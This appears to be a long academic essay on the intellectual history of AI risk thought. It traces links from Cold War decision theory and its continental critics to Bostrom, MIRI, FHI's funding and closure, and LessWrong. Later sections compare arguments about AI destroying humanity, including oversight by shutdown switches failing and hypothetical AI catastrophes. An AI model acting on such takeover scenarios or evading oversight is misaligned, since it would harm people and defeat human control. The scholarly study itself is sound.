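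Bostrom's own best-known calculation has a more mixed origin. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time:

- 10⁹ years × 10⁹ people ÷ about 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives
- A cut of one millionth of one percentage point in the risk of extinction = 10⁻⁸
- 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

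On these figures, even that tiny reduction is worth as much as saving a hundred million people. Bostrom derives from such calculations a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for altruists and concedes that estimates of the risk rely heavily on subjective judgement. Critics of such estimates make much stronger objections.

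The calculation multiplies a probability by a value, as RAND's analysts did, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not require the value to be proportional to the number of lives. A person may value each additional life a little less than the last and still satisfy the theorem's four conditions. Bostrom explicitly uses an ethical standard rather than a particular agent's utility function. Under this standard, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and it does not matter when people live. These assumptions come from moral philosophy. He quotes the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in 1984 that the difference between a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and a war that kills 99%.

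RAND's strategists did not usually reason this way about annihilation. According to RAND's *No Highway to High Purpose*, a conflict between ends cannot be resolved by choosing one and ignoring the rest, even if the chosen end is reducing the risk of annihilation. A deterrence strategist accepts some risk of nuclear war to protect other things, such as political freedom. Bostrom's calculation makes almost any such trade look bad.

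Cold War decision science also reached AI risk thought through mainstream analytic philosophy. The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked with RAND, studied how people coordinate when each must guess what the others expect. Isaac (2018), in *Strategy as Intellectual History*, discusses this kind of problem and refers readers to *Convention*, in which the Princeton philosopher David Lewis drew on Schelling to give the standard account of common knowledge. Lewis and Robert Nozick also wrote on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice. Rationalists later built their own decision theories around it.

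### The critics

In *One-Dimensional Man*, the leading critical theorist Herbert Marcuse (1964) criticised RAND by name, quoting its newsletter on a war game called SAFE. A Blue team had to keep a force strong enough to deter attack, while a Red team tried to achieve superiority. Both spent imaginary defence budgets on about seventy items from menus on the wall. The director could start a war without warning to see how well each side's forces performed, and when the game ended the players met for coffee and cake.

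Marcuse objected that "the calculus takes care of conscience". In his view, people who identify with the system and work out its best moves can make mistakes, but they no longer think they can do wrong. According to the newsletter, SAFE could not represent negotiation, and Marcuse called this the one hope left. A glib newsletter is weak evidence about RAND's research, but his footnote on Herman Kahn, RAND's most famous strategist, is stronger. In 1959 Kahn suggested planning fallout shelters by studying how people had survived in concentration camps and crowded freight cars. Marcuse examined the attitude behind such calculations and did not try to show that any of them was incorrect.

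Jürgen Habermas, a younger member of the Frankfurt School, made a more exact argument in *Technology and Science as "Ideology"* (1968), written for Marcuse's seventieth birthday. He distinguished two kinds of action. In purposive-rational action, which includes maximizing expected utility, people choose the best means to a given end. In interaction, people settle norms by talking to one another. Habermas thought both were legitimate and rejected Marcuse's hope for a different kind of science. In his view, ideology begins when governments treat questions about how to live as technical problems, leaving citizens nothing to discuss. One of his examples was Kahn's forecast of coming inventions, including new techniques for surveillance and for changing people's personalities.

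The German dispute over positivism is a weaker match. At a meeting of sociologists in Tübingen in 1961, Karl Popper presented twenty-seven theses on the social sciences. He argued that social scientists should propose solutions to problems and try to refute those solutions, and should explain people's actions by the logic of their situations, a method he took from economics. Theodor Adorno, the Frankfurt School philosopher, replied that society itself contains contradictions, so a theory that leaves them out misrepresents it, and that criticising theories of society requires criticising society. Habermas and Hans Albert continued the argument for years, and Popper later complained that hardly anyone had discussed his theses.

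Popper's method of explaining actions by the logic of the situation resembles the rational-actor model. But he always denied being a positivist, and he rejected the idea, central to Bayesian reasoning, that probability measures how well evidence supports a theory. Adorno's reply to Popper is therefore not a reply to Bostrom's intellectual predecessors.

Heidegger criticised cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines that the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. In his 1964 text *The End of Philosophy and the Task of Thinking*, he predicted that cybernetics would soon guide all the other sciences. He described it as a theory of how to steer human planning and labour, and wrote that it turned language into "an exchange of news". He argued that philosophy was ending by being completed, because the sciences had taken over its old task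 of describing the different regions of reality, such as nature, history and art. In his view, though, the sciences treated their basic concepts only as working hypotheses and equated truth with efficiency.

Bunge's distinction between laws and rules is a good answer to the charge about truth, because it separates what is true from what merely works. Heidegger's prediction looks more plausible now that the same computing methods are used in biology, translation and war, but he was writing about steering in general and did not discuss utility or game theory. Wiener had doubts too. He refused to help with weapons research after the war, and in 1960 he warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. AI safety researchers now quote this warning as an early statement of the problem they work on.

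### Dissenters at RAND and cybernetics in Paris

RAND's staff disagreed about the role of judgement in the mid-1950s. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a study of the institute's archives, compares two games that simulated the Cold War. Helmer and other mathematicians designed the first, in which players managed nineteen countries with simple economies. A table set the damage from hydrogen bombs, so that a first attack might destroy half of a country's capital and kill 30% of its population. Helmer wanted the player to act as "something like an analogue computer". In one session the United States and the Soviet Union began by using hydrogen bombs, and the player running an invented Middle East then occupied both countries.

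RAND's social scientists thought this design ridiculous and made their own game, in which players drew on their knowledge of history and politics. Nobody in it used a nuclear weapon. One participant recalled that people who recommended bold policies in their publications became cautious once they had to make the decisions. The study attributes the difference between the games to the second game's realism, which made players feel responsible. This is plausible, but the games also differed in rules and players, and RAND no longer has a machine that can play the recordings of the first game.

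The social scientists had European roots too. Hans Speier, one of the designers, had studied in Heidelberg under the sociologist Karl Mannheim. Paul Kecskemeti, who translated Mannheim into English, objected that even the most quantified social science rests on data that involve "interpretation and hence judgment". Adorno's allies could have agreed. Interpretive German sociology was represented at the institute that Marcuse mocked, but it lost the internal argument, and the mathematicians' approach came to dominate nuclear strategy.

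Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, attacked Savage's theory on its own terms in 1961. He described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on drawing red than black, which suggests they expect fewer than 30 black balls. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they expect more than 30. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, yet Ellsberg thought the choices reasonable. By the 1960s, according to Amadae, RAND's staff had also lost faith in game theory as a science of warfare. In 1965 RAND even published an attack on AI by Hubert Dreyfus, a reader of Heidegger.

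French theorists borrowed from the sciences that continental philosophers are supposed to have resisted. Bernard Dionysius Geoghegan's book *Code* (2023) traces how information theory and cybernetics spread from American foundations and laboratories to the linguist Roman Jakobson and the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. Lévi-Strauss treated marriage rules as a system of communication and recommended von Neumann and Morgenstern's book to social scientists. Jacques Lacan lectured on psychoanalysis and cybernetics in 1955. Derrida began *Of Grammatology* (1967) with the cybernetic "program", which he thought would still count as a kind of writing. In *RAND Narratology*, Puckett finds a similar overlap between narrative theory and RAND's war planning.

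Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute, seems to have seen no such kinship. Its *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) promises "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". RAND's social scientists would have rejected that contrast, since their game depended on players taking a story seriously.

### Descent and resemblance

AI risk thought did inherit ideas from Cold War decision science, but they were mostly mathematical. Omohundro cites von Neumann for the theorem on which his argument depends, and he learned it as part of microeconomics, which by then was also a foundation of AI textbooks. RAND's influence here was at most indirect. The connection would be closer if Amadae is right that economists would probably not have accepted rational choice theory without the military's early support. Weintraub (2017), in *Game theory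 and cold war rationality*, warns that accidents of time, place and person undermine linear stories about such theories. This applies to hostile histories as much as to flattering ones.

Marcuse and Habermas wrote about people at RAND, while Adorno and Heidegger wrote about ideas that resemble RAND's. All four criticized the use of calculation where people ought to judge, not the theorem itself. That criticism applies more easily to Bostrom, who uses expected value to tell people what to do, than to Omohundro, who uses it to predict what a machine will do and regards the result as a disaster.

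Omohundro's chess robot is close to the figure Marcuse feared, an agent that calculates perfectly and has no conscience. RAND's theorists had presented the rational actor as a model for statesmen, whereas AI risk thinkers treat it as the danger. Omohundro wants designers to add "prosocial terms" to the machine's utility function and governments to create and enforce laws to govern it. Habermas's argument implies, however, that choosing those terms is a political question, which the people affected should settle by discussion first.

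## The institutional record of AI risk thought

Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments grew into a field because a few organisations paid people to work on them. The two most important in the early years were a small American non-profit that Yudkowsky helped to found and an institute that Bostrom ran inside Oxford's philosophy faculty. If institutions brought the analytic–continental split into AI risk thought, there should be signs of it in who founded these organisations, who funded them and whom they let in.

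### Mailing lists and a lucky dinner

Bostrom and Yudkowsky knew each other through transhumanism, a movement to radically extend human lives and abilities through technology. According to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a book chapter on Bostrom's institute, both belonged to the Extropians, an online transhumanist community, and often corresponded. Yudkowsky had left high school to teach himself.

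Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000 (*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). They wanted smarter-than-human AI to arrive sooner. By 2003, according to the institute's own history, Yudkowsky had realised that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and is based in Berkeley, California.

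Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) owed much to luck. He was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's philosophy faculty when a colleague, Julian Savulescu, told him that the computing entrepreneur James Martin planned to fund research on the future. Former staff say Bostrom won Martin over at a university dinner, though Bostrom remembers no single turning point. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, a small part of which funded the FHI, initially for three years.

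Sandberg (2024), a neuroscientist and one of the institute's first researchers, writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that it is surprising the institute ever started, because academic funders prefer topics with a clear disciplinary home. Much of the institute's early work concerned the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a main subject only after 2009, when one chapter of a book Bostrom was writing on existential risk grew into *Superintelligence* (2014).

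LessWrong came out of both organisations. In November 2006 FHI started a group blog called Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky published long series of posts on reasoning, morality and AI. These posts became the core of LessWrong, which opened in 2009.

The first circle of AI risk thinkers therefore formed on mailing lists, years before any philosophy department took an interest. The lists were selective too, but mainly for enthusiasm about technology. Someone who had learned from Heidegger to distrust technology had little reason to join the Extropians, and the same was true of an analytic philosopher with the same doubts.

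### What the founders had read

Bostrom came to philosophy through German writers. He told Raskin, in *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, that at about fifteen he took home a library anthology of nineteenth-century philosophers, the first serious book he had read, and that he later read Schopenhauer and Nietzsche in German. According to Ough's retelling of a 2015 *New Yorker* profile, he read the anthology in a forest clearing in 1989 and had "a euphoric insight into the possibilities of learning and achievement". When asked about mentors, Bostrom named the dead authors he had read as a teenager.

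Bostrom's university training was different. He studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence at Gothenburg, and later physics and computational neuroscience. His master's adviser, the Swedish philosopher Peter Pagin, wrote "unclear" or "explain" in the margins of his drafts so often that Bostrom suspected him of doing it at random. Bostrom spent a year or two rewriting passages that had seemed clear to him. This illustrates how a student acquires the analytic style, which Williams thought was a matter of habit.

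Bostrom's reading of Schopenhauer and Nietzsche rules out a language barrier as the reason for his silence about the German-speaking critics of technology, but it does not show that he knew these critics and rejected them. Both philosophers died before Heidegger, Arendt or Anders published anything, and many analytic philosophers have enjoyed Nietzsche. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* calls the field's silence about existential philosophy an "avoidance" and a "dismissal", words that imply a decision. Nothing in these recollections shows that Bostrom made one.

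His early colleagues came from several fields. Toby Ord had moved from computer science to philosophy, and Eric Drexler was an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. The faculty interviewed Sandberg in a room named after Gilbert Ryle, the philosopher who had mocked Husserl at Royaumont. Sandberg explained some neuroscience to the panel and mentioned his web design skills.

### Who paid

Sandberg's history gives FHI's main sources of money.

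| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

The early funding came with conditions. Amlin paid for research on whether insurers who all use the same catastrophe models might fail together, which Sandberg admits was not a natural fit. The staff also felt obliged to write papers that other academics would recognise. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, freed them from most of these constraints. Its two grants totalled more than three times all the funding listed above them in the table.

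Open Philanthropy's dealings with MIRI are the best available evidence of what the foundation was looking for. In 2016 it sent MIRI's recent papers to its own technical advisers and to eight outside academics, seven of them professors of computer science. The advisers judged the papers, taken together, comparable to one to three years' work by a bright but unsupervised graduate student. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year and gave $500,000 instead. It explained that few others had worked on the problem for so long, that MIRI had helped to define it, and that MIRI shared the foundation's values, "particularly with respect to effective altruism". By July 2022 Open Philanthropy's support had passed $14.7 million, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

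Open Philanthropy gave a grant to MIRI, which it described as outside mainstream academia. A foundation looking for analytic philosophers would have been unlikely to choose MIRI, so the grant suggests that donors paid people who shared their worry about AI, whatever their training. This favours money as a rival explanation. But the values the donors shared had roots in analytic philosophy. Ord helped to found effective altruism after reading the Australian philosopher Peter Singer's argument that if you would ruin your coat to save a child from drowning in a pond, you should give the price of the coat to save a child far away. The argument is typical of analytic ethics because it extends an everyday judgement to a new case by appealing to consistency. A donor persuaded by it might well see little use in a continental philosopher such as Adorno. Lists of grants cannot settle which explanation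 is right, because they leave out people who never applied.

The sums have since grown much larger. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave more than $205 million to groups working on the transition to advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Recipients include universities, non-profits and individual researchers. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the magazine has little reason to exaggerate when it complains that a small circle of donors dominates the field.

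### How people got in

FHI had two sets of hiring standards, its own and the faculty's. Bostrom wanted "brainpower especially" and people willing to work where no method yet existed. He gave them short contracts, and Sandberg estimates that the institute offered to extend about 30% of them. The faculty put outside members on the appointment panels and expected conventional credentials, in practice a postdoctoral post at an elite university. Sandberg recalls that it was nearly impossible to hire a senior person from outside philosophy.

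The faculty's rule could have excluded a sociologist from Frankfurt as easily as an engineer, which partly supports the institutional claim. But the rule sorted people by discipline, not by philosophical tradition, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) disliked it. FHI lists philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics among the fields it drew on. The list omits history and sociology, where European criticism of technology has many readers, but it is presented only as examples.

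Outside the universities, getting into the field depends a good deal on whom one already knows. Alex Altair, who runs a small research team, told Transformer that he has to vet strangers who apply, whereas people he knows can simply message him. Staff move between the same few organisations. Daniel Dewey, one of FHI's first two technical researchers on AI safety, was among the three people whose judgements Open Philanthropy reported in the MIRI grant. Newcomers can enter through training programmes, but applications to the best known, MATS, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and it is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard.

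Researchers also publish where outsiders seldom look. Anyone can read LessWrong, and many alignment researchers post their results there first. The AI Alignment Forum, its more selective offshoot, admits as members only people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, usually by posting good alignment work to LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally is not enough, so a professor who has written several books on technology would usually have to start by writing for the rationalists' own site in terms they recognise. Bostrom also described to Raskin a "vast and cavernous netherworld of Google Docs" that people share privately and that scholars outside those circles cannot read.

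The researchers defend this arrangement mainly because it is fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that three months at the frontier of AI are like three years elsewhere, and even the fastest conferences take three months to publish a paper. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers why they avoided academic venues. Some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and others that they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper.

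Proximity strengthens these habits. FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism shared a building in Oxford from 2021, and Transformer reports that the field is now concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers often live with, work with and date one another.

These barriers have kept out people much closer to the field than phenomenologists. Transformer reports that specialists in language processing complain of young AI safety researchers who ignore mainstream academic work and rediscover existing methods. Those specialists write in English, use the same mathematics and study the same models. If AI safety researchers overlook them, the history of philosophy isn't needed to explain why they don't read Marcuse.

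Guest lists are weaker evidence than they look, because they show only who came. Sandberg singles out the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the American philosopher Daniel Dennett from FHI's 2013 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Even if a full list contained no phenomenologist, it would not show whether the organisers thought phenomenology worthless, never thought of it, or sent invitations that people declined. Interviewers can ask about motives.

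### Rationalists on academic philosophy

LessWrong's quarrel with philosophy departments extended beyond the continental ones. In March 2011 its members argued at length over whether academic philosophy was of any use to them. In *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy*, Muehlhauser (2011), who later ran the Singularity Institute, defended academic philosophy and pointed out that the site's standard positions had belonged to a movement within it for half a century, the naturalism of Quine. Quine held that philosophy is continuous with science and that the study of knowledge is a branch of psychology. He had also treated postmodernism as sophistry.

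Muehlhauser's main target was a central method of analytic philosophy, conceptual analysis. It works like this:

1. A philosopher proposes a definition, for example that justice means telling the truth and returning what one owes.
2. Someone imagines a case that fits the definition but seems wrong. Plato's example is returning weapons to a friend who has gone mad.
3. The philosopher revises the definition, and the search for counterexamples begins again.

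The method depends on intuitions about cases. Psychologists have found that, outside mathematics, most human concepts lack the neat boundaries it looks for, and that people still find some fallacies convincing after reflection. Muehlhauser concluded that most philosophers did not know how minds produce the intuitions they used as evidence. Even his defence of philosophy ended with advice to learn statistics, AI and cognitive science instead of reading Quine.

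Yudkowsky found this too generous. He replied beneath the post that he had worked out his positions in ethics himself, when his theory of safe AI needed them, and then used Google to find the nearest philosophical equivalent. He thought it reasonable to "simply ignore the field of philosophy" because some ideas are easier to reinvent than to look up and modify. He offered free will as a test. A naturalist philosopher is content to call uncaused choice nonsense, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to know which algorithm in the brain makes people feel they have free will.

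In one of the good objections among the replies, a reader took up Yudkowsky's claim that a person looking at a green cup sees a picture in the visual cortex. The reader answered that the person sees a cup, which stands on a table and weighs some grams, and that no picture in the brain does either. The claim also requires something inside the head to look at the picture, a mistake that Dennett, an analytic philosopher, had criticised years before and that Yudkowsky repeated by ignoring philosophy. Another commenter defended isolation, arguing that people who work out the consequences of their assumptions on their own make mistakes and repeat old work, but also find new ideas.

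Muehlhauser soon moved closer to Yudkowsky. In *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline*, published the same month, he ranked analytic philosophy above its rivals for clarity, rigour and mathematics, but thought it only slightly better at avoiding confusions of language. In *A reply to Mark Linsenmayer about philosophy*, written to the host of a philosophy podcast, he guessed that 88% of physics and 99% of philosophy is "crap". Another reader complained that his proposed syllabus for philosophers left out political theory. Habermas thought that subject indispensable for deciding what technology should serve.

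These exchanges make it hard to describe the rationalists as defending analytic philosophy against outsiders. They did not single out continental philosophers for neglect, and they were also rude about analytic philosophers at Oxford, where Bostrom worked. But they were only a few people writing on a blog in 2011, and Muehlhauser counted FHI's work among the useful things philosophy had produced.

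The two traditions nevertheless fared differently, and here style seems to have mattered. When Yudkowsky searched for equivalents to his own ideas, he found "reflective equilibrium", "moral functionalism" and "analytic descriptivism", all terms from analytic ethics. A reader can quickly compare an analytic philosopher's definition with his own without studying the rest of the philosopher's work. He can't do this with Heidegger's *Gestell*, because its meaning depends on the rest of Heidegger's account of how things appear to people. Someone who looks for equivalents only after developing his own ideas will therefore tend to find analytic ones, even if he despises both traditions equally.

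### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosophy faculty and FHI fell out. The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and the largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and it closed the institute on 16 April 2024 with much of the £13.3 million grant unspent.

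FHI's former staff blame bureaucracy. One administrator invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into the institute's account. Jan Kulveit, who led a successful project forecasting the spread of COVID-19, told Ough that he could not expand it to the whole world because the university would have found it too difficult to accept the donor's money. In a statement that the Oxford Times reprinted, Bostrom described "a pressure to conform" on a team of mostly non-philosophers inside a philosophy faculty.

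Some insiders also blame FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member, wrote that being uncooperative constantly did it serious harm, and Sandberg concedes that it neglected university politics. Its reputation suffered again in January 2023, when Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians in 1996. But the freeze had begun more than two years earlier, so the email cannot have started the dispute.

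Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of the institute, thought the faculty wanted peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals that other scholars would cite, while FHI wanted "cool ideas that could improve the world". If he is right, the most important academic centre of AI risk thought was isolated even within an analytic faculty, after nineteen years of shared administration. Closeness did help where interests overlapped, since FHI got on well with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which was in the same office building until 2021.

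The faculty's reasons remain unclear. Oxford said only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and that the institute had made an important contribution. Chris Timpson, who became the faculty's chair in 2018, declined to comment to Ough, so nearly everything public about the quarrel comes from people who worked for Bostrom.

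## What counts as a good argument on each side

The claim about style concerns what each side accepts as an argument. Checking it requires comparing texts, because institutional records show only who hired and funded whom. Two works on AI and the end of humanity make a useful pair. One is an article by three analytic philosophers, and the other is Hecker's Cambridge thesis, which uses Heidegger to interpret research on existential risk. The pair probably understates how far apart the two styles can be, because Hecker wrote for English-speaking examiners in a politics department and carefully defines terms.

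### An argument with two premises

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, examine this argument:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.
3. Therefore AI systems will destroy humanity.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. "Extremely powerful" means able to threaten humanity's survival. Destruction includes extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It does not include a world where AI governs but leaves people free in their private lives. The argument covers the next few thousand years.

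The three philosophers do not treat the premises as certain. They use the argument to sort the ways in which humanity might survive, which they call survival stories. In each story one of the premises is false:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that give it no reason to destroy humanity.
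- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that tries.

Humanity needs only one of these stories to come true, but Cappelen and colleagues find serious difficulties in each. A defender of the technical plateau may say that "superintelligence" makes no sense because intelligence is not a single quantity. Cappelen and colleagues reply that millions of merely human-level systems could be dangerous enough if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. A ban would require rivals to give up a race that each hopes to win.

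Alignment is harder than it first looks, because an indifferent AI would be safe enough but companies want AI workers that serve them against their competitors. If a powerful system left for outer space, the laboratories would build a more useful one. Oversight depends on human supervisors and shutdown switches, which sometimes fail, and small risks add up. For example, a one-in-a-thousand risk each year leaves only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand years.

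Several of these replies depend on considering a long time span. Cappelen and colleagues respond to doubts about whether current methods can produce planning by saying that these concern decades, not millennia. They grant that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but point out that no such halt has yet lasted a thousand years. Someone who cares mainly about the next fifty years could accept both replies and remain fairly optimistic.

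They also hope to shift the burden of proof, so that sceptics have to explain how humanity will survive. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, welcomes the change. Debates about AI usually assume that humanity will survive and ask how likely a catastrophe is, whereas this approach assumes destruction and asks what could prevent it. Vredenburgh thinks this divides up the possibilities better and so leads to better justified probabilities. However, the new starting point is not neutral. Listing the ways humanity could die makes each one look far-fetched, and listing the ways it could survive has the same effect, so neither list shows which assumption to start from.

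### How the future became a set of risks

Hecker asks about starting points. The thesis examines why people find it natural to see the future as a set of risks to manage, without trying to settle whether AI will destroy humanity. It relies on Heidegger's distinction between what is correct and what is true. It is correct to call the moon a shiny object in the night sky, but that hardly tells anyone what the moon is. Likewise, it is correct that technology is a means to human ends, but Heidegger thought that people who stop there will answer every problem technology causes with more technology.

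Hecker finds this pattern in research on existential risk, which distinguishes natural risks, such as asteroids, from man-made ones. But the researchers also believe that people could deflect an asteroid or survive its impact with enough preparation, so extinction by asteroid counts as a failure to prepare and the distinction disappears. The physicist David Deutsch, whom Hecker quotes, makes a similar point about people who froze to death on top of the materials for a fire because they did not know how to light one. Once every risk is a technical problem, long-term survival depends on developing more technology.

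This leads to what Hecker considers the field's central paradox. Its members want to save humanity, but they look at the future from a standpoint where people can in principle redesign everything, including themselves, which makes it hard to say what they are trying to save. Hecker points to Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord of the Future of Humanity Institute, whose proposed definition of an existential catastrophe, an event that causes the loss of "a large fraction of expected value", no longer mentions human beings.

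In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues imagine that people upload themselves into digital minds and merge with their machines. They class this as a special case of alignment, in which humanity survives as a type of AI. They also quote the American judge Richard Posner, who observed that we think of early hominids as having died out, not as having become us. They then go on to the next case, whereas Hecker would stop to think about Posner's remark.

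### Premises and how they fail

For Cappelen and colleagues, a premise is a statement that is true or false and that a reader can deny while accepting the rest. Its exact wording matters little, and they write of their definitions that "the reader is free to substitute their own terms throughout". Heidegger starts from a description, and its wording is part of the claim. He took the expression "human resources" as evidence that people had begun to see one another as stock. An analytic philosopher would say that nothing changes if a company writes "staff" instead, but for Heidegger the change would remove a piece of evidence.

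A critic can refute the article in fairly definite ways, by defending one of the survival stories against its difficulties or by describing a way of surviving that fits none of the four. Cappelen and colleagues consider several odd cases, such as rescue by God or a lasting stalemate between hostile AIs, and treat them as limiting cases of oversight.

An interpretation can fail even though it has no such list of weak points, as Hecker's treatment of Heidegger shows. Heidegger said that mechanised farming was "essentially the same" as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers and the production of hydrogen bombs. Habermas objected that looking for essences in this way erases the differences that matter. Hecker adds that Heidegger showed almost no interest in human extinction, and therefore turns to Arendt and Anders. Anders had objected that in an age of death camps and atomic bombs, the task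 was to protect the human beings who exist. An analytic philosopher could accept all these objections.

Heidegger also protected his view from criticism by calling every attempt to think about the present in terms of decline or catastrophe "merely technological behaviour". Anyone who points to a danger he overlooked thus seems to confirm his diagnosis. But he warned that an "uncanny change" was coming over the world, and by his own rule that warning is technological behaviour too. Analytic philosophers expose a real fault here when they ask what would count against a claim.

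### History and the right to object

Cappelen and colleagues use historical precedents, such as the abolition of slavery, the chemical weapons treaty and the accident at Three Mile Island, to judge how likely a lasting ban on AI research is. Hecker uses history to show that a way of seeing the world has a beginning. He borrows a sketch from Hubert Dreyfus in which the ancient Greeks encountered things in their beauty and power, medieval Christians saw creatures to catalogue, and modern people see objects to control. If so, treating the future as a set of risks is only one way of seeing it. An analytic philosopher will answer that the germ theory of disease also has a beginning, which doesn't make it less true.

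The two texts also require different things of their critics. The journal *Philosophy of AI* published an open call for replies to the article, whose authors ask optimists to answer them "story by story". A critic can do this without knowing Heidegger or any other past thinker, but has to accept the question as they put it, so someone who thinks it is the wrong question has no story to defend. A critic of Hecker needs a better interpretation of the risk literature or of Heidegger and his students, which takes years of reading.

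Hecker notes that the risk researchers could reply that in the short term they know exactly what they want to protect, namely the humanity that exists now, whatever people may become later. Hecker thinks Heidegger, Arendt and Anders would call this "a red herring", because the puzzle about human value already exists. But the reply is better than that, because people can protect a forest without knowing exactly how few trees would still make one, and they can try to prevent extinction without deciding whether an uploaded mind is human. The puzzle matters when someone offers a doubtful case, such as uploading, as the way to survive.

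### Judged by the other side's standard

By the analytic standard, Hecker changes the subject. A reader could agree with the whole thesis and still not know whether AI will kill everyone, and Hecker says openly that the validity of the argument for AI risk is not the topic.

By Hecker's standard, the article leaves out the most important question, because Cappelen and colleagues never ask what technology is. They write that AI systems "will continue to improve their capabilities", as if nobody were building them. This complaint is only half fair, because the cultural plateau story describes people deciding to stop, and Cappelen and colleagues discuss at length what could persuade them.

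One part of that discussion would alarm a critical theorist. If a ban is humanity's best hope, preventing accidents can do harm, because a shocking accident may bring the ban about. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Nobody then bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system destroys humanity. They add that this does not mean people should let any particular accident happen. Marcuse, who thought RAND's calculations had taken the place of conscience, would still have objected that the argument treats the city as an item in a calculation. In analytic terms, the objection is that it is wrong to use some people's deaths as a means of saving others, and many analytic moral philosophers believe something like this.

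Analytic philosophers can understand Hecker's best criticism of the older AI risk literature without translation, because it is a charge of equivocation, a change in the meaning of a term between two steps of an argument. When writers in that literature say that machines will surpass people in every field, they rely on a broad, everyday idea of human intelligence, but when they explain the danger, they mean only skill at reaching goals. Hecker wrote in 2018, when almost every AI system did one narrow task, and the thesis's doubts about AI progress are out of date, but the criticism does not depend on them. Cappelen and colleagues largely escape it, because they define power by what a system can do and do not need superintelligence for their argument.

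Another of Hecker's points also makes sense in engineering terms. A machine has to distinguish human beings from everything else in its data before anyone can give it human values. Yudkowsky's warning that an AI may treat people only as atoms it could use for something else is close to what Heidegger feared. Hecker notes that some safety researchers already work on how an AI should represent the world.

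Heidegger's own idea of the danger is much harder to translate, because he thought the danger was treating everything as something to estimate and control. An analytic philosopher could add to the list of bad outcomes a future in which humanity survives but sees everything, including itself, as material. That would make the danger one more outcome to estimate and prevent.

A Heideggerian reading also loses something, because it treats the argument about AI as a symptom of an outlook. It may explain well where the argument came from, but it leaves out whether the premises are true. Some critics have compared expectations of superintelligence to religious faith, and Hecker concedes that the resemblance does not show the expectations are wrong.

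Cappelen and colleagues and Hecker both cite Dreyfus, but for different purposes. Hecker cites his argument that AI researchers' confidence rested on an unstated philosophical assumption. Cappelen and colleagues list him in a footnote with other doubters of AI methods, to support the idea of a technical plateau. The analytic philosophers thus use his criticism of an assumption to support a forecast. They had access to his work and read it for what their own question needed, as one would expect if the claim about style is right.

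### Hermeneutics for engineers

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi 2026), by an engineer at Harvard, brings hermeneutics into technical work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. In a common way of training language models, developers write principles such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm". Annotators, who may be people or other AI models, compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and training makes the model favour answers like it. Razeghi argues that a principle does not settle what it requires in a particular case, so someone has to judge which facts matter and which principle comes first. The argument draws on Hans-Georg Gadamer, the German author of *Truth and Method*, who held that people work out what a rule or text means partly by applying it.

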